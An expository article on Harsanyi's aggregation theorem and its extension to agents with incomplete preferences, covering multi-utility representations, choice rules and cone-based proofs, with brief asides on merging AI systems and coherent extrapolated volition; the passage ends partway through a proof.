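# Harsanyi-style aggregation of agents with incomplete preferences

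## What is being merged, and what did Harsanyi prove?

Preference aggregation is the study of how several agents, each with its own preferences, can act as a single agent, and what that agent should prefer. Many theorems in the field show that no method of aggregation can satisfy some list of reasonable conditions, but one of its central theorems, by the economist John Harsanyi, is a positive result. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi considered parties who each maximize expected utility and together form an agent that also does. He proved that if this agent agrees with the parties wherever they are unanimous, its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. The theorem holds only for agents that can rank every pair of options. People often cannot, and it is doubtful that rationality requires it. Economists and philosophers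 have therefore asked how much of the result still holds for agents that leave some pairs unranked.

Economists call the single agent "society" or "the social planner". The more general name is the *merged agent*, because the mathematics does not depend on who the parties are. Harsanyi had welfare economics in mind, where the problem is to rank policies on behalf of the people who live under them, and he used the theorem to argue for utilitarianism. *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) lists other possible merged agents, including the European Union deciding for its member states and a person torn between several moral theories. Writers on AI have discussed two more, a merger of rival AI systems and an AI that serves many people. For the first, the forum page *values handshakes* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagined a paperclip-making superintelligence and a thumbtack-making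 one that meet and would rather not fight. If both put the first one's chance of victory at 60 percent, they could replace themselves with a successor that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix, and the successor could use each resource for whichever product it suits better. For the second, the forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if it knew and understood more. The post concludes that such an AI must maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities or risk making a choice that is bad for all of them.

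### Lotteries, preferences and utility

Agents rank *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. For example, leaving an umbrella at home when rain and sunshine are equally likely is a lottery with an even chance of getting wet or staying dry. A sure outcome is also a lottery, with probability one on that outcome.

The basic relation is weak preference. An agent weakly prefers lottery p to lottery q if it holds p to be at least as good as q. It strictly prefers p to q if it weakly prefers p to q but not q to p. It is indifferent between them if it weakly prefers each to the other, and it has a *preference gap* between them if it weakly prefers neither to the other.

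Expected utility theory rests on four axioms, which go back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. *Completeness* requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers one to the other. *Transitivity* requires that an agent that weakly prefers p to q and q to r also weakly prefers p to r. *Independence* requires that the agent's preference between two lotteries stays the same when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. For example, if the agent prefers tea to coffee, it must also prefer a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water. *Continuity* requires that when q lies between p and r in the agent's ranking, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. An agent that satisfies all four axioms ranks lotteries as if it had assigned each outcome a number, called a utility, and compared the lotteries' average utilities, weighted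 by probability.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) uses fruit to illustrate how utilities are derived from preferences. Suppose an agent likes bananas most and coconuts least, with strawberries in between. Offer it a choice between a strawberry and a lottery that yields a banana with probability p and a coconut otherwise. The agent takes the lottery when p is close to 1, takes the strawberry when p is close to 0, and is indifferent at some value s in between. That value is the utility of a strawberry, on a scale where a banana has utility 1 and a coconut 0. If an apple's utility, found the same way, is a, then an even chance of a strawberry or an apple is worth as much to the agent as a lottery that yields a banana with probability 0.5s + 0.5a and a coconut otherwise. So the utility of the even-chance lottery is the average of the utilities of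 its outcomes, which follows simply from the rules for multiplying and adding probabilities. The procedure presupposes completeness, since the agent must be able to compare the strawberry with the lottery at every value of p.

The choice of bananas and coconuts as end points was arbitrary. Other end points give different numbers, but the new scale differs from the old one only by a positive factor and an added constant, as Fahrenheit does from Celsius. Both scales represent the same preferences. This freedom to choose the scale matters later for the weights.

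### The theorem

Harsanyi's theorem connects the merged agent's utility function to those of the parties through a unanimity condition. Two such conditions are in use. *Pareto indifference* requires that if every party is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the merged agent. The *Pareto principle* requires that if every party weakly prefers one lottery to another, so does the merged agent. Write u₁, …, uₙ for the utility functions of the parties and u₀ for that of the merged agent, and suppose that all of them, the merged agent included, satisfy the four axioms. In the version that Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, take as their starting point, Pareto indifference holds if and only if

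u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ

for some real numbers θ₁, …, θₙ and γ. The Pareto principle holds if and only if the same is true with weights θ that are all zero or greater. The constant γ makes no difference to any choice.

Pareto indifference alone is thus compatible with negative weights. For example, an agent that minimizes the sum of everybody's utility is indifferent wherever all the parties are, although nobody would agree to become part of it. Harsanyi's own proof used only Pareto indifference, and he suggested a stronger condition in a footnote. The Pareto principle excludes the minimizing agent but still allows a weight of zero, which amounts to ignoring a party. Excluding zero weights requires adding that the merged agent strictly prefers a lottery whenever some party strictly prefers it and no party objects.

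Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an example to explain why the merged agent's utility is a sum, rather than a product or a minimum. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one lottery, a coin flip decides whether both get their favourite or both get coconuts. In another, the flip decides which of them gets their favourite while the other gets a coconut. In either lottery, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Both are therefore indifferent between the lotteries, so the merged agent must be too. If its utility is set at zero for the outcome where both get coconuts, then its utility for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry must equal its utility for giving only Ann her favourite plus its utility for giving only Bob his. The first term depends only on Ann's preferences and the second only on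 Bob's.

This argument assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur together with any outcome for Bob. Hänni presents a geometric proof that doesn't need this assumption. With finitely many outcomes, a utility function can be written as a vector with one entry per outcome. A change from one lottery to another is also a vector, whose entries are the changes in probability and sum to zero. A party is indifferent to a change when the change is perpendicular to its utility vector. Suppose the merged agent's utility vector were not a linear combination of the parties' vectors and the constant vector. Then it would have a component perpendicular to all of them, and a small change of probabilities in that direction would leave every party indifferent but not the merged agent, which would violate Pareto indifference. The proof for the Pareto principle instead uses the cone of all combinations that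 give the parties nonnegative weights. If the merged agent's vector lay outside this cone, a hyperplane through the origin would separate the two, and some change perpendicular to it would make the merged agent worse off without making any party worse off.

### Two goods and two parties

For example, suppose outcomes are amounts g and h of two goods, written (g, h), and each agent's utility function is wg + (1−w)h, where w is the weight it puts on the first good. The first party has w = 0.3 and the second has w = 0.7. Both want more of either good, but they would trade one for the other at different rates.

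By the theorem, a complete merged agent that satisfies the Pareto principle has the utility function

θ₁(0.3g + 0.7h) + θ₂(0.7g + 0.3h), with θ₁ and θ₂ nonnegative,

up to a constant. Leave aside the degenerate case in which both weights are zero and the merged agent is indifferent to everything. Dividing by θ₁ + θ₂ then gives wg + (1−w)h once more, with

w = (0.3θ₁ + 0.7θ₂) / (θ₁ + θ₂).

This is an average of 0.3 and 0.7, so the merged agent's w lies between them, end points included. A merged agent outside the range would turn down trades that both parties want. With w = 0.8, for example, it would refuse to give up one unit of the first good for three of the second, because it counts a loss of 0.8 against a gain of 0.6. The first party would gain 1.8 units of utility from this trade, and the second would gain 0.2.

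Inside the range, the Pareto principle does not constrain the merged agent in this way. In a one-for-one exchange of the first good for the second, the first party gains 0.4 and the second party loses 0.4. A merged agent with w = 0.4 accepts the exchange, one with w = 0.6 declines it, and one with w = 0.5 is indifferent.

Besides bad exchange rates, the theorem excludes an extra term for equality between the parties. In the example, (5, 5) for certain and a coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) both give each party an expected utility of 5, but after the flip one party ends up with 7 and the other with 3. A merged agent that cares about equality might well prefer the sure outcome. If we add a tenth of a unit of each good to both prizes of the coin flip, both parties strictly prefer the flip, but a merged agent with more than a slight taste for equality still rejects it. The post on coherent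 extrapolated volition argues in this way that an extra term for equality risks a choice against everyone's wishes.

Some readers of the post were not persuaded, and their counterexample concerns the assumption that the merged agent satisfies the axioms. Suppose one party cares only whether 90 percent of the universe becomes paperclips, the other cares only whether 90 percent becomes staples, and each would have a 30 percent chance of winning a fight. A merged agent that leaves neither of them worse off than the fight would have to prefer a coin flip between paperclips and staples to either one for certain. No expected utility maximizer prefers a lottery to each of its prizes. Another participant replied that the parties can toss the coin first and then build whichever agent the toss selects. This gives both parties a fair chance, but, as the first commenter objected, the agent they build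 does not embody their joint preferences, because the compromise lies in the coin toss.

### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem proves that weights exist but leaves their values open. Every list of nonnegative weights yields a merged agent that satisfies the Pareto principle, and the choice among them decides how much each party gets. "Equal weights" means nothing by itself, because doubling a party's utility function changes none of its preferences, yet its weight must then be halved to keep the merged agent the same. Scott Alexander's 60–40 mix has the same problem, because someone must first decide how many thumbtacks count for as much as one paperclip.

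Even when the merged agent and the utility functions are fixed, several lists of weights may fit. If a third party with w = 0.5 is added to the two-goods example, a merged agent with w = 0.5 behaves the same whether all the weight is on the third party or all of it is split equally between the first two.

Amartya Sen raised a related objection to Harsanyi's use of the theorem as a foundation for utilitarianism. Classical utilitarianism fixes the weights in advance, one per person, whereas the theorem allows them to change whenever anyone's utility function does. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, answered this objection by looking for one rule that covers every possible combination of utility functions. If the merged agent's ranking of two options depends only on the utilities the parties assign to them, then a single list of weights works for all combinations. Sen also denied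 that these utilities measure well-being. For instance, if well-being of w corresponds to a utility of √w, the sum of utilities favours giving two people five units of well-being each over giving one person ten and the other none, although total well-being is the same. This is a serious problem for a theory of the good, but it matters less for parties who only want a merged agent that acts on their preferences.

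### Gaps and indifference

All of this assumes that preferences are complete, with no gaps. A gap is easy to mistake for indifference, since in both cases the agent strictly prefers neither option. The usual way to tell them apart is to improve one option slightly. The philosopher Joseph Raz's example is a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist and prefers neither. Suppose the legal career now comes with a slightly higher salary. If she had been indifferent before, she would have to prefer the improved legal career, because it is better than something exactly as good as the musical one. Many people in her position would still be undecided, and if she is, she had a preference gap and was not indifferent. A gap need not survive every improvement, and a large enough salary might make her prefer the legal career.

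The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces versions of this small-improvement test for preferences back to the 1950s, when R. Duncan Luce published one that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Philosophers disagree about what the test proves about which career is in fact better. One career may be better, or the two may be equally good, without the person knowing which is the case. John Broome holds that it is indeterminate which of the ordinary relations (better, worse or equally good) obtains, while Ruth Chang holds that the careers stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". The aggregation theorems do not need an answer, because they start from preferences. Danan and colleagues give two reasons to allow gaps in preferences. People may be truly unable to rank some options, or they may have complete preferences that an observer knows only in part.

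The same test works with goods. A complete agent with w = 0.5 is indifferent between (10, 10) and (9, 11), and prefers (9.1, 11) to (10, 10). An agent without a settled exchange rate between the goods may rank neither pair. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, describes such a consumer, who is glad to gain an apple and an orange but has no preference either way about giving up two oranges for four apples.

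Whether or not the consumer makes the trade, her choice need not reveal a preference. In the ordinary sense of "preference", a person can pick an option without thinking it at least as good as the alternative. If the word simply meant choice, there would be no gaps by definition. The mathematician and economist Robert Aumann had the ordinary sense in mind when he questioned completeness in 1962. In a passage that Lederman quotes, he called it "perhaps the most questionable" of all the axioms of utility theory. He thought that completeness, like other axioms, was inaccurate as a description of real life, but unlike them, he also found it hard to accept as a requirement of rationality.

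Without completeness, the fruit procedure no longer yields a single number. An agent might take the strawberry when the chance of a banana is below 50 percent, take the lottery when it is above 80 percent, and have no preference in between. It then has no single utility function to put into Harsanyi's sum. Danan and colleagues proved that a more general form of the weighted sum still holds, with a set of utility functions for each agent. Their result doesn't settle whether the merged agent must be undecided wherever the parties are or may have preferences where none of them does, or which kinds of unanimity should bind it. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) proposes aggregation rules that secure forms of unanimity Danan and colleagues had overlooked. Disagreement about the probabilities themselves adds a further difficulty because, as Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain,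 Harsanyi's theorem does not carry over from known probabilities to uncertainty in general. An agent with incomplete preferences may also be open to exploitation through a series of trades that it has no reason to refuse individually but that together leave it worse off. This possibility raises the questions of whether the parties would do better to settle their preferences before they merge and, if they did not, how they would bargain over the terms.

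## How can an agent maximize expected utility without complete preferences?

An agent that leaves some pairs of lotteries unranked can still satisfy the other axioms of expected utility theory. As McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recount in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested that such an agent's utility would be a vector of several numbers rather than one, but did not work out the theory. Economists did so over the following sixty years. In this theory, the agent has a set of utility functions, called its *utility set*, and weakly prefers one lottery to another only if every function in the set gives the first at least as much expected utility.

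### From one function to many

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, began with a single utility function. If the agent strictly prefers p to q, the function must give p more expected utility, and if the agent is indifferent, it must give them the same. The converse can fail. When the function gives p more expected utility than q, the agent may strictly prefer p or have a preference gap between the two.

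In the two-goods example, suppose an agent has not settled on a weight w for the first good but finds any weight from 0.4 to 0.6 reasonable. It weakly prefers one bundle to another if the first is at least as good at every w in this range. The functions with w = 0.45 and w = 0.5 then both meet Aumann's condition. Each gives a *completion* of the agent's preferences, a complete preference relation that keeps all the existing preferences and fills the gaps.

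Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, points out that an agent that maximizes such a function never picks an option when it strictly prefers another available one. But the function does not determine the agent's preferences. The function with w = 0.5 would work equally well for an agent whose range runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and for an agent with complete preferences and w = 0.5. In a 1964 correction, Aumann reported that one of the original theorems was false as stated. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

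Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells used a set of utility functions instead of one in a 1998 working paper, later published as *Multiperson utility* (Baucells and Shapley 2008). They studied coalitions whose members each have complete preferences. If such a coalition prefers an option only when all its members do, its preferences are incomplete wherever the members disagree, and the members' utility functions together describe its preferences exactly. An individual with incomplete preferences has the same mathematical structure.

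Their result relied on a technical assumption that is hard to justify as a condition on preferences, and when there were infinitely many outcomes, it did not guarantee that the functions in the set were expected utilities. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) removed both limitations for a broad class of outcome spaces.

### The representation theorem

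The theorem keeps transitivity and independence but replaces completeness with *reflexivity*, the requirement that the agent weakly prefers every lottery to itself. Continuity also has to be reformulated, because an agent with incomplete preferences may rank q between p and r yet find no mixture of p and r exactly as good as q, just as the undecided agent in the fruit example found no lottery exactly as good as the strawberry. Under the new axiom, if a sequence of lotteries p₁, p₂, … converges to p, another sequence q₁, q₂, … converges to q, and the agent weakly prefers each pₙ to qₙ, then it must weakly prefer p to q.

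For finitely many outcomes, the theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy reflexivity, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if there is a convex set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

the agent weakly prefers p to q ⇔ E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in U.

Here E_p(u) is the expected utility of p according to u. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. The formula is a *multi-utility representation* of the preferences.

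Under the formula, the agent strictly prefers p to q if every function gives p at least as much expected utility as q and at least one gives it more. The agent is indifferent if every function gives both lotteries the same expected utility. It has a preference gap between them if one function gives p more and another gives q more.

### Why the theorem holds

One direction is easy to check. Expected utility is continuous, and a mixture's expected utility is the weighted average of its components' expected utilities, so any preference relation defined by unanimity among a set of utility functions satisfies the four axioms. The other direction uses the same geometry as Hänni's proof of Harsanyi's theorem. With finitely many outcomes, p − q is the vector of changes in the outcomes' probabilities when the agent moves from q to p. The change counts as welcome if the agent weakly prefers p to q.

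The first step is to prove that whether a change is welcome depends only on its direction, and not on its size or on the lottery from which the agent starts. Suppose the agent weakly prefers r to s, and p − q = λ(r − s) for some positive number λ. Then p + λs = q + λr, and dividing by 1 + λ turns both sides into lotteries:

(p + λs)/(1 + λ) = (q + λr)/(1 + λ).

By independence, the agent weakly prefers the lottery on the right, (q + λr)/(1 + λ), to (q + λs)/(1 + λ), which has s in place of r. It therefore weakly prefers (p + λs)/(1 + λ) to (q + λs)/(1 + λ). These two lotteries are p and q, each mixed with the same chance of s, so by independence the agent weakly prefers p to q.

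Now let C be the set of all positive multiples of welcome changes. By the first step, the agent weakly prefers p to q exactly when p − q belongs to C. The set has three further properties:

- It is a cone, meaning that it contains every positive multiple of its members.
- It is convex, because the sum of two welcome changes is also welcome. If the agent weakly prefers p to q and r to s, then by independence it weakly prefers an even mixture of p and r to one of q and r, and that in turn to one of q and s. The total change is half the sum of p − q and r − s.
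- It is closed, meaning that it contains the limits of its sequences. To see this, start from the lottery q that gives every outcome the same probability. Any sufficiently small change leads from q to another lottery. If a sequence of changes in C converges, we can scale all of them down by the same factor and add them to q. The agent weakly prefers each resulting lottery to q, so by continuity it also weakly prefers their limit to q.

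The last step turns this cone into utility functions. A utility function gives p at least as much expected utility as q when its product with p − q, summed over outcomes, is at least zero. The *dual cone* of C is the set of utility functions for which this sum is at least zero for every change in C. So if the agent weakly prefers p to q, every function in the dual cone gives p at least as much expected utility as q. If the agent does not weakly prefer p to q, then p − q lies outside C. Since C is closed and convex, a hyperplane through the origin separates it from p − q. The vector perpendicular to this hyperplane that points toward C's side is a utility function in the dual cone, and it gives p less expected utility than q. The dual cone therefore represents the preferences.

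In the two-goods example, both cones fit in a plane. The utility functions are linear in g and h, so the agent treats a lottery like its average bundle, and we can describe any change by the average gain or loss of each good. A change (Δg, Δh) is welcome if 0.4Δg + 0.6Δh and 0.6Δg + 0.4Δh are both zero or greater. The edges of this cone point in the directions (3, −2) and (−2, 3). Along the first edge, the agent gains three units of the first good for every two it loses of the second. Along the other, the goods are swapped. The edges of the dual cone point in the directions (0.4, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.4), which are the agent's two extreme utility functions. If the agent is less decided, the cone of welcome changes is narrower and the cone of utility functions is wider.

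With infinitely many outcomes, the difficult part is proving that C is closed. Dubra and colleagues prove this when the outcomes form a compact metric space, such as all sums of money between zero and a fixed maximum. McCarthy and colleagues show that a weaker continuity axiom, which concerns only mixtures, is enough for a multi-utility representation when the space of lotteries has countably many dimensions. In every space with uncountably many dimensions, some preferences satisfy this axiom and independence but have no such representation. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) proves further versions of the result for lotteries with finitely many possible prizes. Outside the theory of lotteries, Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-free utility theory*, builds an ordered group from an agent's trade-offs and shows that the admissible utility functions are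 exactly its dual cone.

### How unique is the set?

Many different sets of utility functions represent the same preferences. In the example, the two functions with w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 represent the same preferences as the whole range between them, because if both give one lottery at least as much expected utility as another, so does every weighted average of the two. Changing the scale of any function in the set also leaves the preferences unchanged.

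The preferences uniquely determine the dual cone. For finitely many outcomes, Danan and colleagues state that a convex set of utility functions represents the preferences if and only if it generates the dual cone once we add all positive multiples, all constants and all limits. To see why two sets that represent the same preferences must generate the same cone, suppose that one cone contained a function v that the other lacked. A separating hyperplane would then give us a vector, with one entry per outcome, that has a positive inner product with v but not with any function in the other cone. Because both cones contain all constants, positive and negative, the vector's entries must sum to zero, so it is a multiple of the difference between two lotteries. The two sets would then represent different preferences between these lotteries.

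This form of uniqueness determines the boundaries of a utility set but gives it no natural midpoint. The plain average of the functions with w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 has w = 0.5. If we first double the second function, the average is proportional to 1.6g + 1.4h, so w is about 0.53. An agent that wanted to complete its preferences by averaging its utility functions would first have to choose a scale for each one, which is the same problem the parties to a merger face when they choose weights.

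A function of Aumann's kind nevertheless always exists under the assumptions of Dubra and colleagues. If the set contains finitely many functions, any sum that gives each of them a positive weight is such a function, because when the agent strictly prefers p to q, no term of the sum is lower for p and at least one is higher. For infinite sets, Manolo picks a sequence of functions that comes arbitrarily close to every member of the set and adds them with weights that shrink fast enough for the sum to converge.

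The set reduces to a single function exactly when the preferences are complete. For every change, a complete agent welcomes the change or its reverse. The cone C is then a half-space, or the whole space if the agent is indifferent between all lotteries. The dual of a half-space contains only one function, up to positive multiples and added constants, which is the ordinary uniqueness result for utility.

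### A gap as a range of exchange rates

Suppose the agent with w from 0.4 to 0.6 holds the bundle (0, 10), and someone offers it some of the first good in return for part of the second. It weakly prefers the new bundle (g, h) if

0.4g + 0.6h ≥ 6 and 0.6g + 0.4h ≥ 4,

because (0, 10) has utility 6 at w = 0.4 and utility 4 at w = 0.6. It weakly prefers to keep (0, 10) if both inequalities point the other way. The table gives the result for three possible trades.

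| Bundle after the trade | Agent prefers (0, 10) | Preference gap | Agent prefers the new bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (g, 7) | g is 2 or less | g is between 2 and 4.5 | g is 4.5 or more |
| (g, 4) | g is 4 or less | g is between 4 and 9 | g is 9 or more |
| (g, 1) | g is 6 or less | g is between 6 and 13.5 | g is 13.5 or more |

In every row, the gap covers the same exchange rates. The agent prefers to trade if it gets at least 1.5 units of the first good for each unit of the second, and prefers not to if it gets two thirds of a unit or less. In a graph with g on the horizontal axis and h on the vertical, the gap is a wedge with its tip at (0, 10). Its sides are the lines from the tip to (15, 0) and to (6⅔, 0), which contain the bundles that are as good as (0, 10) at w = 0.4 and w = 0.6 respectively. The agent prefers every bundle above both lines to (0, 10), and prefers (0, 10) to every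 bundle below both.

As the small-improvement test predicts, a gap inside the wedge remains after a small improvement. The agent has a gap between (0, 10) and (6, 4), and it still has one if we add a tenth of a unit of each good to the second bundle. If we added only the first good, it would take three units to make the agent prefer the second bundle.

Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, propose measuring gaps by their width. For a lottery over sums of money, the width is the highest sure amount that the agent cannot rank against the lottery, minus the lowest. The same idea gives the bundle (0, 10) a width of 15 − 6⅔ = 8⅓, using amounts of the first good instead of money. A complete agent would have a width of zero, since only one amount would be as good as the bundle.

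### What does the agent choose inside a gap?

The representation describes what the agent prefers, but not what it does when it has to choose between (0, 10) and (6, 4). The usual advice is to choose an option that is at least as good as every other, but neither bundle meets that standard. *Decision Theory for Agents with Incomplete Preferences* (2013) cites Amartya Sen's distinction between this rule, which he called "optimizing", and "maximizing", which requires only that no alternative be better than the chosen option. Both (0, 10) and (6, 4) meet the requirement for maximizing.

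Sen's weaker requirement, now known as *maximality*, permits any option unless the agent strictly prefers another available option. The philosopher Isaac Levi's stricter rule, *E-admissibility*, permits only options that are best according to some function in the set. *Conditional Choice with a Vacuous Second Tier* states this rule for agents with both a set of probability functions and a set of utility functions. An option is then E-admissible if it maximizes expected utility for at least one pair of a probability function and a utility function. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast the two rules for sets of probabilities in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*.

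The rules rarely differ when there are only two options, but they can differ when there are three. Suppose the agent chooses among (10, 0), (0, 10) and the compromise (4.9, 4.9), which has utility 4.9 at every w. The compromise is better than (10, 0) at w = 0.4 and better than (0, 10) at w = 0.6, since each of those bundles has utility 4 there. So the agent strictly prefers neither of them to the compromise, and maximality permits it. But at every w, at least one of the extreme bundles has a utility of 5 or more, so the compromise is never best and E-admissibility excludes it.

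Evren gives a more everyday example, in which an academic named Klaus must book a restaurant for a visiting speaker without knowing whether she prefers meat or vegetarian food. One restaurant specializes in meat, another in vegetarian dishes, and a third offers both at a lower quality. Klaus has no preference between any two of them. But if the third restaurant's quality is low enough, he would do better to toss a coin between the two specialists, since each type of guest would then have an even chance of an excellent meal. In the example with goods, a coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) yields (5, 5) on average, and the agent strictly prefers the flip to (4.9, 4.9).

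So whether the compromise is a mistake depends on whether the agent can use a coin. If it can choose any lottery over the available options, maximality excludes the compromise too. Evren proves that in that case, under slightly different assumptions about preferences, the two rules always agree. The economist Yuval Heller has proposed that a rational agent should avoid the compromise even when nobody offers it the coin flip, because it can always toss its own coin. One might reply that after the toss Klaus will have booked a restaurant that he does not prefer to the compromise. Lederman uses this feature of coin flips to argue against the independence axiom.

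E-admissibility also has a problem at the edges of the utility set. The agent strictly prefers (3, 8) to (0, 10), because (3, 8) is better at every w above 0.4 and equally good at w = 0.4. Yet if these are the only two options, E-admissibility permits (0, 10), because it ties for best at w = 0.4. A simple fix is to require that an option pass both tests. Evren instead changes the representation, so that the agent strictly prefers one lottery to another only when every function gives the first more expected utility. The agent then has a gap between (3, 8) and (0, 10), and the rule no longer conflicts with the agent's strict preferences. However, the agent can then fail to prefer an option that is better by some of its functions and worse by none.

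### Keeping the status quo

Neither rule depends on what the agent already has. Truman Bewley proposed one that does in a 1986 paper, later published in a journal as *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002). Under this *inertia* rule, the agent keeps the status quo unless it strictly prefers an alternative. Bewley wrote about agents that are unsure of probabilities, but the rule works equally well for a set of utility functions. An agent that holds (0, 10) won't trade it for (6, 4), and an agent with the same preferences that holds (6, 4) won't trade it for (0, 10).

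According to *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000), Bewley wanted to prevent an inconsistent series of decisions. An agent that accepted every trade it had no preference against could exchange (0, 10) for (6, 4) and then (6, 4) for (0, 9), ending up with less than it started with. Under the inertia rule, it would refuse the first trade and accept only trades that it preferred to what it already had.

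The rule also makes definite predictions about the prices an agent will accept. The agent in the example gives up a unit of the second good only for at least 1.5 units of the first, and gives up at most two thirds of a unit of the first to obtain a unit of the second. At any rate in between, it does not trade. Karni and Vierø find a corresponding pattern in a simple model of investment. The more incomplete an investor's preferences are, the more security prices can change without prompting a trade, and the wider the range of portfolios the investor might hold.

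Inertia has two drawbacks. Two agents with identical preferences can end up with different bundles merely because they started with different ones, and neither will switch even if an outsider sees no reason for the difference. The rule also applies only when there is a status quo. A student who must become either a lawyer or a clarinettist has no existing career to keep, so the rule does not determine which to choose.

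### Indecision or incomplete information?

So far, the utility set has represented an undecided agent. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2013), in *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*, also allow it to represent an agent whose complete preferences the social planner knows only in part. Each function in the set is then one that the agent might have, as far as the planner can tell, and finding out which one it has may be impossible or too expensive. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* suggests that the functions may instead represent tastes the agent might have in the future. This case is intermediate, because the agent itself lacks the information.

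Both readings use the same mathematical representation, but they lead to different predictions about choice. Suppose the agent has a definite w, and an observer knows only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Then the agent never chooses (4.9, 4.9) from the three bundles above, since no value of w makes it best. E-admissibility is therefore the natural rule for predicting this agent's choices, whereas a truly undecided agent might well choose (4.9, 4.9) as a compromise.

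Another test is to offer the agent a trade and its reverse. Suppose an agent with a definite w strictly prefers not to give up one unit of the second good for 1.2 units of the first. Its w must then be below about 0.45, so it must be willing to give up 1.2 units of the first good for one of the second. An undecided agent that follows the inertia rule refuses both trades. The test is not conclusive, because an agent with complete preferences may also refuse both if trading takes effort.

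An experiment by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl (2019), which Karni and Vierø describe, avoids part of this problem. Participants chose between a bet and a series of lotteries with the same prizes and different known chances of winning. Each time, they could also choose an even mixture of the bet and the lottery. Someone whose preferences are complete and satisfy independence has a reason to choose the mixture only when the bet and the lottery are equally good, which can happen for at most one chance of winning. About half of all participants chose the mixture several times and sometimes refused to pay a little to keep it. People who simply liked mixtures should have been willing to pay, so this behavior is closer to what one would expect from people with incomplete preferences. Because the bet had no stated probability, these participants may have been unsure about its chance of winning rather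 than about the value of the prizes.

This distinction affects how the set can be made smaller. If the agent has a definite w, asking more about its preferences can narrow the set, in principle to a single function. If the agent is undecided, accurate answers will only reveal the set's boundaries, and the set will shrink only if the agent forms new preferences.

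## What does Harsanyi's theorem say when preferences are incomplete?

Harsanyi's weighted sum uses one utility function per party. A party with incomplete preferences has a set of utility functions, so forming the sum requires picking one from each party's set. Danan and colleagues proved that the theorem needs only this change and one technical condition. If the merged agent satisfies the Pareto principle, each of its utility functions is a weighted sum of functions picked in this way, with no negative weights.

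For the exact statement, suppose that there are finitely many outcomes and n parties, and that all the parties and the merged agent have preferences with a multi-utility representation. Write U₁, …, Uₙ for the parties' utility sets and U₀ for the merged agent's. The Pareto principle then holds if and only if every function u₀ in U₀ has the form

u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ,

where each uᵢ belongs to Uᵢ, the weights θ are zero or greater, and γ is a constant. The weights and the picked functions may differ from one member of U₀ to another. If every agent has complete preferences, each set needs only one function, and the statement reduces to Harsanyi's.

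In the two-goods example, suppose the first party finds any w from 0.2 to 0.4 reasonable and the second any w from 0.6 to 0.8. A weighted sum of one function from each party is, up to scale, a function whose w lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The merged agent's utility set can therefore be any range inside these limits. It may include values between 0.4 and 0.6, which neither party finds reasonable. It cannot include 0.9, because the merged agent could then turn down trades that both parties want.

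The theorem limits which utility functions the merged agent may have but doesn't require it to have all of them. The merged agent may therefore have complete preferences, for instance with w = 0.5, even though both parties' preferences are incomplete. It may also be undecided over the whole range.

### Why the theorem holds

One direction is immediate. If every utility function of every party gives p at least as much expected utility as q, then so does any sum of these functions with nonnegative weights.

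The other direction uses the cones from the representation theorem. Let Cᵢ be the cone of changes that party i welcomes and C₀ the cone of changes that the merged agent welcomes. The dual cone C* of a cone C is the set of utility functions that give every change in C a value of at least zero.

If a change lies in all of the cones C₁, …, Cₙ, every party welcomes it. By the Pareto principle, the merged agent welcomes it too, so the intersection of the parties' cones lies inside C₀.

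Taking duals reverses this inclusion, because a function that gives every change in a cone a value of at least zero also does so for every cone inside it. C₀* therefore lies inside the dual of the intersection.

Let S be the set of all sums of one function from each of C₁*, …, Cₙ*. The dual of the intersection consists of the functions in S and their limits. Every function in S belongs to the dual, because each of its terms gives a value of at least zero to any change that everyone welcomes. Limits of functions in S belong to it for the same reason. The dual contains nothing else. Suppose a function v is neither in S nor a limit of functions in S. As in the uniqueness argument for utility sets, a separating hyperplane gives us a vector d, a multiple of some change from one lottery to another, whose product with v is negative and whose product with every function in S is at least zero. S contains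 each Cᵢ*, because we can pick the zero function for all the other parties. So every function in each Cᵢ* gives d a value of at least zero, which means that every party welcomes d and d lies in the intersection. But v gives d a negative value, so v is not in the dual. This rule for the dual of an intersection is standard, and *On reachability and null-controllability of nonstrict convex processes* (2021), a paper on control theory, also uses it.

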